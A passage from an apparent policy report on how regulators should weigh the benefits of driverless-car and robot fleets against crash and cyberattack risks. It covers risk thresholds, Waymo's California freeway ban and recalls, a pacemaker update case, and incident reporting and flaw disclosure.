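Finally, supporters of precaution would hold a technology back until its developer has shown that it is safe. Schneier quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial after as many deaths as driverless cars have caused. The author adds that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. Several readers of Schneier's blog replied that doctors stop a trial when more people die on the drug than in the comparison group, not whenever someone dies. Their reply is convincing for ordinary crashes, where human drivers provide the comparison, but less so for a fleet-wide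 attack, because the fleet's record so far doesn't include one.

### Koopman's objections to a bare average

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, agrees that the cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but he argues that this isn't enough. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a scenario in which every American car becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But each of the 10,000 victims is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Hardly anyone would accept this result, despite the 75% fall in deaths. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen. He uses the example to argue that people also care about "risk hot spots", which are patterns of harm that share a cause or fall on a vulnerable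 group.

Koopman also thinks the average death rate for human drivers is harder to calculate than it looks. He and his co-author William Widen, a law professor, point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest type of road and the most dangerous. A comparison that ignores road type could therefore show a large improvement where there is none, or hide a real one. Comparing averages can also lead people to credit the computer driver for the effects of other equipment. In one of their hypothetical examples, driverless cars have 10% fewer deaths than the cars people drive now, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, and the same cars would be even safer with a person driving.

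Another objection, which applies directly to attacks, is that forecasts based on past crashes assume cars fail independently. Cars with the same software can fail together after a bad update or a power cut. A lecture slide by Koopman (2024) multiplies a near-zero probability by a catastrophic consequence and gives the answer as "???".

Koopman instead proposes several requirements, and a fleet must meet every one, however well it does on the others. It must match human drivers on average, avoid substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and follow road rules and the industry's safety and security standards. He also wants regulators to look at deaths per head of population, since cheap robotaxis might draw people off trains and increase the total distance driven. He sees no reason to wait for perfection once a fleet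 meets every requirement.

The Argument answers several such objections. Zipper wrote that driverless cars make mistakes people wouldn't, such as driving into floodwater. The Argument replies that people do that too, and that a critic should compare how often each kind of driver does something dangerous that the other wouldn't. It also says there is no need to wait for death statistics, because the difference in serious injuries is already large. As for comparing Waymo with the average human driver, it notes that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than American roads in general, so Waymo looks better when compared with local drivers.

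These replies deal well with the objection about the human average. For Waymo, the insurance claims also largely resolve the objection about extra equipment, and its crash figures show no concentration of crashes among pedestrians or cyclists. But the objection about shared failures remains, because a car can be better than people at every measured task and still share a server with the rest of its fleet.

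Koopman acknowledges that a fleet meeting all his requirements might at first save fewer lives than one that doesn't. A fleet must meet every requirement before launch, so adding one can delay a launch but never bring it forward. Much of his argument is also a prediction that the public will turn against a fleet with hot spots. A regulator can take that prediction seriously, and plan for a backlash, without agreeing that a hot spot outweighs the lives saved.

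### One fleet under each rule

Consider an invented fleet that drives 1 billion miles a year, about five times as far as Waymo's cars do now. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 11 deaths over that distance. Suppose that the fleet causes 80% fewer, or 2.2, and so averts 8.8 deaths a year. The 80% is borrowed from Waymo's record on injuries, not deaths. Now suppose that an attack killing 100 people has a probability $p$ of happening in any one year. The expected number of lives saved each year is

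$$8.8-100\,p,$$

which reaches zero at $p=8.8\%$.

The EU's ceiling allows fewer attacks. At 25 mph the fleet operates for 40 million hours a year, so the ceiling permits four deaths. Ordinary crashes account for 2.2, which leaves 1.8 for attacks and limits $p$ to 1.8%. Applying the ceiling to attacks stretches it beyond its purpose. The JRC's methods for meeting it deal with other failures, and the JRC says the EU has little experience evaluating the residual risk from attacks on automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds a similar gap in the UN and EU rules, which use human driving as their baseline and leave unclear how to handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

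| Rule | Highest yearly chance of the attack that it allows |
|---|---|
| Safer than human drivers on balance | 8.8% |
| EU's indicative ceiling, applied to all deaths | 1.8% |
| HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths | 0.02% |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome | 0% |

HSE's limit is 440 times stricter than the one set by balancing lives lost against lives saved. The last row applies an extreme form of precaution that compares only the worst years. About 102 people die in the fleet's worst year, compared with 11 under human drivers, so the fleet fails this test however unlikely an attack is. ALARP has no row because it depends on what else the operator could do to reduce the risk.

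Suppose from here on that the chance of the attack is 2% a year. The fleet then saves an average of 6.8 lives a year, but no single year has that result. Over ten years, there is an 82% chance that no attack happens and the fleet saves 88 people, and an 18% chance of at least one attack, in which case the fleet kills at least 12 more people over the decade than human drivers would have.

The 2% figure is invented. Nobody knows the true figure for a real fleet, and nobody can work it out from a past record. Under the exact form of the rule of three, a fleet would need 33 years without such an attack to show with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 8.8%, and about 15,000 years to show that it is below 1 in 5,000.

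The operator has more control over how many people one attack can kill. If it splits the fleet into ten groups and an intruder can reach only one of them, an attack might kill 10 people instead of 100. The fleet then saves lives on average unless such attacks happen in at least 88% of years. A decision-maker who trusts that the groups are separated can approve the fleet with only a rough estimate of $p$.

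### How much to spend on a further reduction

ALARP requires the operator to ask what else it could do to reduce the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, explains how to judge whether a measure costs too much. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 money. The operator may refuse a measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For risks close to the unacceptable region, the guidance mentions a suggested upper limit on cost of ten times the benefit.

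With a 2% chance of attack each year, the expected toll is two deaths a year. If splitting the network halves that, it prevents one expected death a year, and the operator should be ready to spend between £1.65 million and £16.5 million a year on it. The higher figure is only about 1.7 pence per mile driven. A fleet that saves lives overall could still fail this test if its operator left out an affordable protection.

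### Whether a hundred deaths at once are worse

HSE's limit for 50 or more deaths comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. After improvements to the plants, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby only just tolerable, and HSE turned that judgement into a numerical limit. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a very different danger, such as a burst dam. A robotaxi fleet has a relevant difference from these installations, because it prevents deaths of the same kind as those it might cause.

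The later guidance extends the limit to other sizes of accident by keeping the number of deaths times the permitted frequency constant:

$$N\times F(N)=50\times\frac{1}{5{,}000}=0.01 .$$

The limit is then 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and 1 in 1,000 a year for those that kill ten or more. At 2% a year, the hypothetical fleet's risk is 200 times the limit. Splitting the fleet into ten groups would reduce that to 20 times the limit, if the chance of an attack stays the same.

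A fleet that poses an intolerable risk to the city as a whole can still be acceptable under the limits on individual risk. Crashes and attacks together are expected to cause 4.2 deaths a year. If that risk falls evenly on five million people, each person's annual risk of death is about 0.84 in a million, which HSE calls broadly acceptable.

One reason to treat a large accident as worse than many small ones is that it can overwhelm hospitals and might frighten people back into cars that kill more of them. An assessor can estimate these effects and add them to the total, but adding a fixed penalty for size as well would count them twice. HSE moved in this direction. In its guidance, it says researchers had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents, and it tells inspectors to rely on expected deaths. It also says that it did not at the time force operators to reduce a risk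 that was excessive only in this collective sense.

Rejecting the fleet for exceeding the 1 in 5,000 limit would mean giving up 6.8 lives a year to avoid a less frequent but more visible loss. It makes more sense to treat exceeding the limit as a sign that one attack can reach too many cars.

### When a year's wait saves lives

Waiting is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. Suppose that a year's work would halve the chance of the attack, from 2% to 1%. Keeping the fleet off the road for that year costs 6.8 lives, and the lower risk then saves one life a year. The wait pays for itself after

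$$T=\frac{8.8-100\,p}{100\,(p-p')}=\frac{6.8}{1}\approx 7\ \text{years},$$

where $p'$ is the chance of an attack after the fix. If the company would replace the vehicles or their software within five years anyway, the wait never pays for itself.

The result depends heavily on the size and likelihood of the attack. These figures all assume that the wait halves the chance:

| Deaths in an attack | Yearly chance | Lives saved per year without the fix | Extra lives saved per year by the fix | Years to repay a year's wait |
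|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 8.4 | 0.2 | 42 |
| 100 | 1% | 7.8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 100 | 2% | 6.8 | 1 | 7 |
| 100 | 4% | 4.8 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 2% | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2% | −1.2 | 5 | None |

In the last row the fleet costs more lives than it saves, so waiting is better from the start.

The calculation also assumes that the company can't make the fix while the cars are running. If it can, and the work takes a year either way, deploying at once saves 6.8 lives in the first year and as many as waiting does in each later year. If the work takes longer on a fleet in service, waiting saves more lives in this example only if the in-service fix takes nearly eight years. New software or separate server accounts shouldn't take that long. A separate emergency brake, or a new internal network that authenticates commands, is harder to add after launch, so a regulator has more reason to require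 those beforehand.

Waiting a year can also be useful if people learn something that could change the decision. Suppose experts think the yearly chance of the attack is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, at which deploying would lead to a net loss of 1.2 lives a year. If a year of testing would reveal the true figure, the decision-maker could deploy only if it was 1%, which would save an average of 3.9 lives a year across the two cases. But if the two possibilities were 1% and 3%, the fleet would save lives either way, and testing wouldn't change the decision. Anyone who proposes a delay for more research should be able to name a possible result that would rule out deployment.

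### Fleet growth and partial launch

A growing fleet prevents more deaths, but the harm from one attack may grow too. The table shows the same fleet once it drives 5 billion miles a year and prevents 44 deaths annually in ordinary traffic.

| How the harm from one attack grows | Deaths in an attack | Net lives saved per year at 2% | Chance at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because new cars join separate groups | 100 | 42 | 44% |
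| In proportion to the fleet | 500 | 34 | 8.8% |
| With the square of the fleet's size | 2,500 | −6 | 1.8% |

The square is a pessimistic assumption, but it has some basis in the traffic model by Vivek and colleagues, in which pairs of stalled cars block a two-lane road. Their model doesn't predict deaths, and real harm couldn't keep growing this way forever. Still, approving a small fleet doesn't justify approving a large one on the same servers.

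Growth also changes how many deaths a delay leads to. Suppose the fleet would drive 100 million miles in its first year and 1 billion a year a few years later, and the harm from an attack is proportional to the fleet's size. If the company can catch up after a pause, it loses only the small first year, which means about 0.7 more deaths. If the pause pushes back every later stage, the fleet ends up a full-sized year behind, and the delay again leads to close to seven deaths.

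A partial launch looks like a natural compromise, but it isn't always the best option. Let $x$ be the share of the full billion-mile fleet that enters service. If the harm from an attack is proportional to $x$, then both the benefit and the risk shrink together, and a half-sized fleet does half as much good or half as much damage. If the harm grows with the square of $x$, the number of lives saved is

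$$8.8\,x-100\,p\,x^2,$$

and the best share is $x=0.044/p$, up to the whole fleet. At a 12% yearly chance of an attack, the full fleet would cost 3.2 lives a year, while one of 37% of the size would save 1.6. At 2% the full fleet is best. A small launch can also be justified as a test, provided that it produces evidence about attacks and not only more miles of ordinary traffic.

### How much safety people ask for

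People say they want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

Without attacks, the hypothetical fleet is five times as safe as human drivers. With a 2% chance of the attack, it is only 2.6 times as safe, which falls short of what Liu and colleagues found tolerable. To remain four times as safe, it would have to keep the chance of an attack below about 0.6%. Even without attacks, it could not be a hundred times as safe, because that would allow only 0.11 deaths a year and ordinary crashes cause 2.2.

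Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will tolerate. Robotaxis are already popular in California, although the people who choose to ride in them may be less worried than those who only encounter them on the street. The JRC accepts that society tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less than crashes by ordinary ones. It says manufacturers may take this into account, and suggests tightening the criteria over time.

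Experiments suggest that people especially dislike harm from something meant to protect them. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Koehler and Gershoff (2003) asked people to choose between pairs of air bags, smoke alarms and vaccines. Most preferred the product with the higher overall risk if the safer one had a 0.01% chance of causing the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. When the same extra risk came from another source, most chose the safer product.

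A driverless car that its maker advertises as a way to save lives is likely to provoke a strong backlash if an attacker uses it to run down pedestrians. The prospect of that backlash is a poor reason to keep the cars off the road, because people whom the cars would have saved would die.

### Whether deliberate deaths should count for more

Murder is worse than careless driving, so people might feel that a fleet that makes murder possible should face a stricter test. A regulator could give each deliberate death a weight $w$, so that the fleet is worthwhile only if $8.8>100\,p\,w$. If $p$ is 2% a year, $w$ would have to exceed 4.4 for the fleet to fail the test. Giving deliberate deaths double weight would already be a strong view, and it wouldn't change the decision.

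For the victim, the harm is the same in either case. The attacker commits an additional wrong, which the operator shares only if it left an avoidable weakness open. HSE gives the comparable example of gas appliances in British homes, which killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s. That risk was below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, but the deaths still caused public concern, especially where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks, and HSE responded with firm enforcement. The same approach would suit attacks, with regulators counting each death once when deciding whether the fleet may run and punishing an operator that neglected a known flaw.

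A successful attack may also attract imitators and lead to more deaths. An assessor should account for this by raising the estimate of $p$ after an attack, which is clearer than including it in the weight given to deliberate deaths.

### Who carries the risk

Total deaths can fall while some people face more danger. Koopman imagines a city in which wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk, while the danger to pedestrians who can't afford the service triples. By his figures, total deaths would still fall. A 2020 European Commission ethics report, which Koopman and Widen cite, recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk than before, even if the total falls.

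That recommendation can be stricter than a simple balance. Suppose that 4 of the 11 people whom human drivers would kill are pedestrians, that the fleet reduces this to 0.8, and that all 100 victims of the attack would be pedestrians. Pedestrians are better off only if the chance of an attack is below 3.2% a year, although the fleet saves lives overall if the chance is below 8.8%. At 2% pedestrians still benefit, with 2.8 expected deaths instead of 4. For a real fleet, the assessor would have to work out who is likely to be near the cars in each kind of attack. A false braking command on a motorway mostly threatens people in vehicles, while a command to accelerate in a shopping street mostly threatens people on foot.

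The timing of a launch also shifts risk between people. Koopman and Widen call it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to extra danger to make the cars safer for later road users. A delay can also shift risk onto today's road users. If the hypothetical fleet waits a year for its fix, about seven more people die on the roads that year, while the fix saves people who would otherwise have died in an attack some years later.

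## Permits, restrictions and recalls

A fleet's expected benefits and risks have no legal effect until an authority acts on them. Some authorities examine a machine before it enters service, while others let the manufacturer launch it and intervene when something goes wrong. Intervening afterwards works better for faults than for attacks, because ordinary use tends to reveal faults, but a security weakness can stay hidden until somebody exploits it.

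### Approval before launch

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that a driverless car meets federal safety standards, and they don't need federal approval before putting it on the road. NHTSA can order a recall later if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. A company that wants to leave out equipment the standards require has to apply for an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House subcommittee advanced in February 2026, would raise that limit to 90,000. It would also require a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027.

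States decide which driverless cars may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. Rules the DMV approved in April 2026 require a company to complete 50,000 miles at each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A company also needs authorisation from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers (California DMV, 2021).

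Fifty thousand miles of testing can reveal a very bad driver, but that is too few miles to show that a driver is good. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, an average person would have an 83% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The testing also includes no attacks unless the testers stage them. Regulators can ask applicants for more than mileage. In a draft of its rules for heavy vehicles, the California DMV (2025) asked for evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and an explanation of why the evidence supports that claim.

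The European Union requires type approval, so a manufacturer can't sell a type of vehicle until a national authority has examined the design, tested sample vehicles and approved the type. The 2022 regulation that contains the EU's indicative ceiling on deaths also requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. As adopted, the regulation covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

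Robots sold in the EU fall under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It lets manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer could argue that a model whose training ended before the sale no longer evolves and is therefore exempt from independent assessment, so a buyer should ask whether anyone outside the company has examined it.

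Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers, so a British regulator will have to judge how a car behaves in particular situations as well as how often it crashes. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

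In China, national ministries announced a pilot scheme in November 2023 for allowing automated vehicle models on the road, and cities decide where robotaxis may operate.

A United Nations forum writes vehicle rules that the EU, the UK, Japan and many other members apply. Its expert group approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. A new UN regulation enters into force at least six months after adoption, so this one can't bind manufacturers before 2027. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, and monitoring after launch. The United States and China don't belong to the agreement under which members recognise each other's approvals, so they would have to adopt any similar rules separately.

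### Where the rules name attacks

A company can comply with a rule about faults without ever considering an attacker. These are the main rules and what they require about attacks:

| Rule | Machines covered | What it requires about attacks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal defect law | Road vehicles | Doesn't name attacks, but a security weakness can lead to a recall | In force |
| California's driverless-car rules | Driverless cars | The company certifies that the car can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false commands | Since 2018 |
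| UN Regulation 155, mandatory in the EU | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | The manufacturer manages listed threats, including hacked servers, corrupted updates and false position signals | All new vehicles since July 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots and other machines | Control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Protection against adversarial examples and poisoned training data | For AI in products, August 2027 in the 2024 text; the Commission proposed August 2028 at the latest |
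| China's standard GB 44495 | Road vehicles | The manufacturer manages cybersecurity risks, and the vehicle passes security tests | New types since January 2026 |

The AI Act is the only one of these that mentions adversarial examples, and it mostly doesn't apply directly to cars. For vehicles that need type approval, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies directly to a robot if the robot's AI performs a safety function that an independent body must assess. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, so a robot maker should confirm when the requirements start to apply and what they cover before relying on either.

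Regulation 155 is better suited to intrusions than to adversarial patches such as stickers. It lists interference with sensors, but it mainly requires manufacturers to identify threats, reduce them and keep watching for new ones. Approval therefore shows that an authority has checked the manufacturer's process and some of its tests. A reviewer still has to ask whether anyone has tested the version now in service against an adversarial patch.

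The British standard of a careful and competent driver could cover some attacks without naming them. A few stickers on a stop sign wouldn't fool such a driver, so a car that drives through the junction because of them fails to meet the standard. The comparison doesn't work for a falsified software update, because human drivers have no equivalent.

American defect law has only a general test of unreasonable risk, which NHTSA used in the Jeep case. A general test can cover attacks nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law, but it mostly applies after the cars are on the road.

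### California's freeway ban

The fullest recent example of a regulator restricting a fleet after launch involved no attack. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the company tracked closures.

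On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

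The recall was a software update that Waymo began installing on 16 June and finished by 29 June. It made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave the zones higher priority, and slowed any car that might already be in one. Waymo also arranged for its remote staff to help any car that drove into a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and resumed freeway rides in late July, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

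The problem also recurred, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or work on the road ahead. The Waymo pulled onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it.

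The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November. The order covered both the deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) and became public six days later. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had recurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrective work after May.

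Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept driving on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and its city service continued, with more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That description is hard to accept after 13 incursions in the spring, a recall, and 11 more incidents in the autumn.

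On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be its whole driverless fleet. It had not finished a remedy, so it kept the vehicles off freeways in the interim. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

### Between withdrawal and acceptance

The DMV also took the harsher steps of revoking and suspending permits. It revoked the permit of Pony.ai, another driverless-car company, after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service.

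With Waymo, the DMV instead narrowed the operating domain by banning the cars from freeways. The known failures were on freeways, where a construction worker may be standing in a lane that the car enters at speed, and the published evidence of benefit came only from city streets. Taking the whole fleet off the road would have given up that benefit.

The restriction still has drawbacks, because some passengers will make the trip in a human-driven car and others will take a longer route through streets with pedestrians and junctions. The DMV would need figures for both to know how much the restriction improves safety overall, but it didn't need them to act on a recurring danger to road workers.

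Waymo used the same approach for flooded roads. While it developed a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its cars and updated their maps, and all affected vehicles had those changes by 20 April 2026. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Without such a requirement, a company could leave a temporary limit in place permanently, or lift it without fixing the fault.

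Restricting where or in what conditions a machine may operate prevents an attack only if the attack depends on the places or conditions ruled out. If a projected sign fools a car only at night, limiting the car to daytime driving removes that danger. An intruder in the fleet's server may be able to delete the restriction, so the equivalent measure against that attack is to disconnect part of the fleet or reduce the number of cars that one server controls.

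California's new rules also let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must stay out of, as Sierra Daily News reports. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This should keep robotaxis away from fires and ambulances, but it also creates a command that moves a whole fleet, so the company has to verify who sent it. Someone who could forge the command might clear a district of robotaxis or push them all into neighboring streets.

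### Obeying a person in the road

Waymo's other recall on 19 November concerned how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

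This was an ordinary fault, but fixing it also affects how easily an attacker can misdirect the car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. Making the car follow hand signals more readily also makes it easier for an impostor to direct. If it follows only people in uniform, an impostor can buy a high-visibility jacket, and the car may ignore a passer-by trying to keep traffic away from a crash.

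A car that proceeds by mistake can enter cross traffic, whereas one that stops by mistake is usually just delayed, although a kidnapper could exploit the stop. A car could therefore stop for almost anyone, but proceed on a wave only when its own sensors show that the way is clear. A test of the update should include someone without authority who waves the car forward, and an officer who signals it to stop and then disappears behind a lorry.

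### When the update carries its own risk

In August 2017 the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, announced a decision about a weakness in the radio link of about 465,000 US pacemakers made by Abbott's subsidiary St. Jude Medical. Someone nearby with commercially available equipment could have changed a pacemaker's settings, drained its battery or made it pace the heart wrongly, though nobody was known to have done this to a patient. Abbott had an update that made the pacemaker check that any device trying to connect was authorised.

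A pacemaker isn't an AI-controlled machine, but its owner faced the same choice as the operator of a fleet with a known flaw. The update could fail. The FDA published failure rates from the company's experience with an earlier update, and multiplying them by 465,000 gives the number of patients to expect if everyone had it:

| Result of the update | Rate | Expected number of devices |
|---|---|---|
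| The device goes back to its old software | 0.161% | 749 |
| The device loses its current settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

Patients had to go to a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA and Abbott advised patients to discuss the update with their doctor at the next regular visit, and advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. They suggested that patients who depended on the device for their heartbeat get the update where staff could provide temporary pacing.

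Let $q$ be the chance that an attack seriously harms a particular patient without the update, and $q'$ the chance with it. If $u$ is the chance that the update itself does so, the patient should have it when

$$q-q' > u .$$

If every complete failure caused serious harm, $u$ would be 0.003%, and the update would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 14 serious attacks across all 465,000 patients. But a patient whose heart needs pacing only occasionally would probably survive a failure, and a clinic can protect one who needs it constantly by having temporary pacing ready, which reduces $u$ without changing the software. Nobody knew $q$, and the absence of reported attacks wasn't enough to determine it.

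If the FDA had refused the update because no one had been attacked, the weakness would have remained for years. Rushing every patient to a clinic, or replacing the devices by surgery, could have harmed more patients than the attack. An urgent update to a robotaxi or household robot requires the same comparison between the risks of updating and the risks of an attack. A slow rollout is more dangerous for these machines, however, because an attacker who reaches a fleet's server can attack every machine at once, while an attacker had to be near each pacemaker.

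### Incident reports

After launch, the authority needs to learn about dangerous behavior before somebody is hurt. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under an order it first issued in 2021. It drew on those reports for collisions with gates, chains and parked cars when it opened an investigation of Waymo in 2024. But crash reports alone would not have revealed the freeway problem, since none of the autumn incidents involved a collision. Companies should also report when a car enters a closed lane, ignores a police officer or stops for an object that isn't there, even if nobody is hurt.

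A company also needs to keep enough data to distinguish an attack from a fault. Stickers and projected signs can be gone before an investigator arrives, so the report should include the raw camera and lidar data from before the event, the software version and the commands the car received. The company should keep a copy that an intruder in the vehicle's systems can't alter.

A regulator's early questions are not enough without follow-up. In its 2024 investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo for information about unauthorised driving in construction zones and about failures to follow people directing traffic. Both faults led to recalls in 2026.

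### What should trigger a restriction

Regulators should not wait for several injuries before acting on a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. NHTSA opened an investigation after one Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop arm out, because the fleet drives so many miles that similar incidents had probably already happened.

It also helps to agree in advance what will happen, because a company under pressure tends to find reasons to continue. In May, Waymo took its cars off freeways within a day. In November, three more incidents happened four days after the cars had driven into the closure near Burlingame. An agreed list might look like this:

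| Event | Immediate restriction | Evidence for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| A car enters a closed road without a crash | Keep the fleet off that type of road | Staged closures with varied cones, signs and lighting, followed by supervised driving |
| The same mistake recurs after a fix | The same, but the regulator decides when it ends | Tests of the new version by someone outside the developer |
| Researchers publish an attack on a sensor the fleet uses | None until tests on the current version, unless the attack clearly works | Failure of the attack after testers have redesigned it for this machine |
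| A vehicle obeys an unauthorised command | Isolate every vehicle that shares its keys or server | A closed entry route, new keys and a search of the other groups for the same intruder |

The last row calls for the fastest response because an intruder who notices the investigation may act before the company can shut them out. That risk doesn't arise when the investigation is into why a car drove into a construction zone.

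### Evidence for lifting a restriction

The DMV has set no date for Waymo's return to freeways. It wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Requiring proof is better than setting a fixed period, because the fault could still be there when the period ends.

A recall fix can be fully deployed without ending the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus could move off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had fully deployed new software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the November 2025 deployment, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix may still have reduced the rate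 of incidents, but the count isn't enough to tell, because the fleet has driven more than half of its total miles since that deployment.

Quiet weeks on the road are also weak evidence. Waymo had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, or $r=0.275$ a day. If incidents were independent, the number of days without one that would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $r$ is

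$$T=\frac{\ln 20}{r}\approx 11\ \text{days}.$$

The fleet would need about 109 days without an incident, at the same freeway mileage, to show that the rate had fallen by 90%. It would probably need more, because the incidents came in clusters, with several cars driving into the same closure. A few supervised cars can't cover that mileage quickly, so most of the evidence has to come from staged closures. If the cars met 3,000 varied closures without entering any, the failure rate for similar closures would probably be below 1 in 1,000.

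Even 3,000 successes are weaker evidence when the threat is an attack, because the attacker can look for a closure that the testers didn't stage. The evidence should therefore include attempts by an independent team to defeat the fix. Service can then return in steps, such as one freeway at night with a few cars, so that a failure affects fewer people and the regulator can easily reverse the decision.

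### Disclosing flaws

Outsiders find many of the flaws, as in the Jeep and Unitree cases, so the operator should give researchers a way to report them and promise not to sue those who act in good faith. The researcher and the manufacturer agree on a publication date. Delaying publication gives the manufacturer time to prepare a fix, but a long delay leaves owners exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. AI systems that search for flaws make this more likely, which is a reason to shorten the delay.

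Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The Act covers many robots but not type-approved cars, whose makers instead report to the approval authority at least once a year under Regulation 155.

A public notice doesn't have to explain how to carry out the attack. Owners need to know which versions have the flaw, what an attacker could make the machine do, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, which version fixes it and what to do until they have that version. The day after the G1 disclosure, owners of Unitree robots didn't know which version would fix the flaw. If no fix exists, the notice should tell owners which functions to switch off or to keep the robot away from people.
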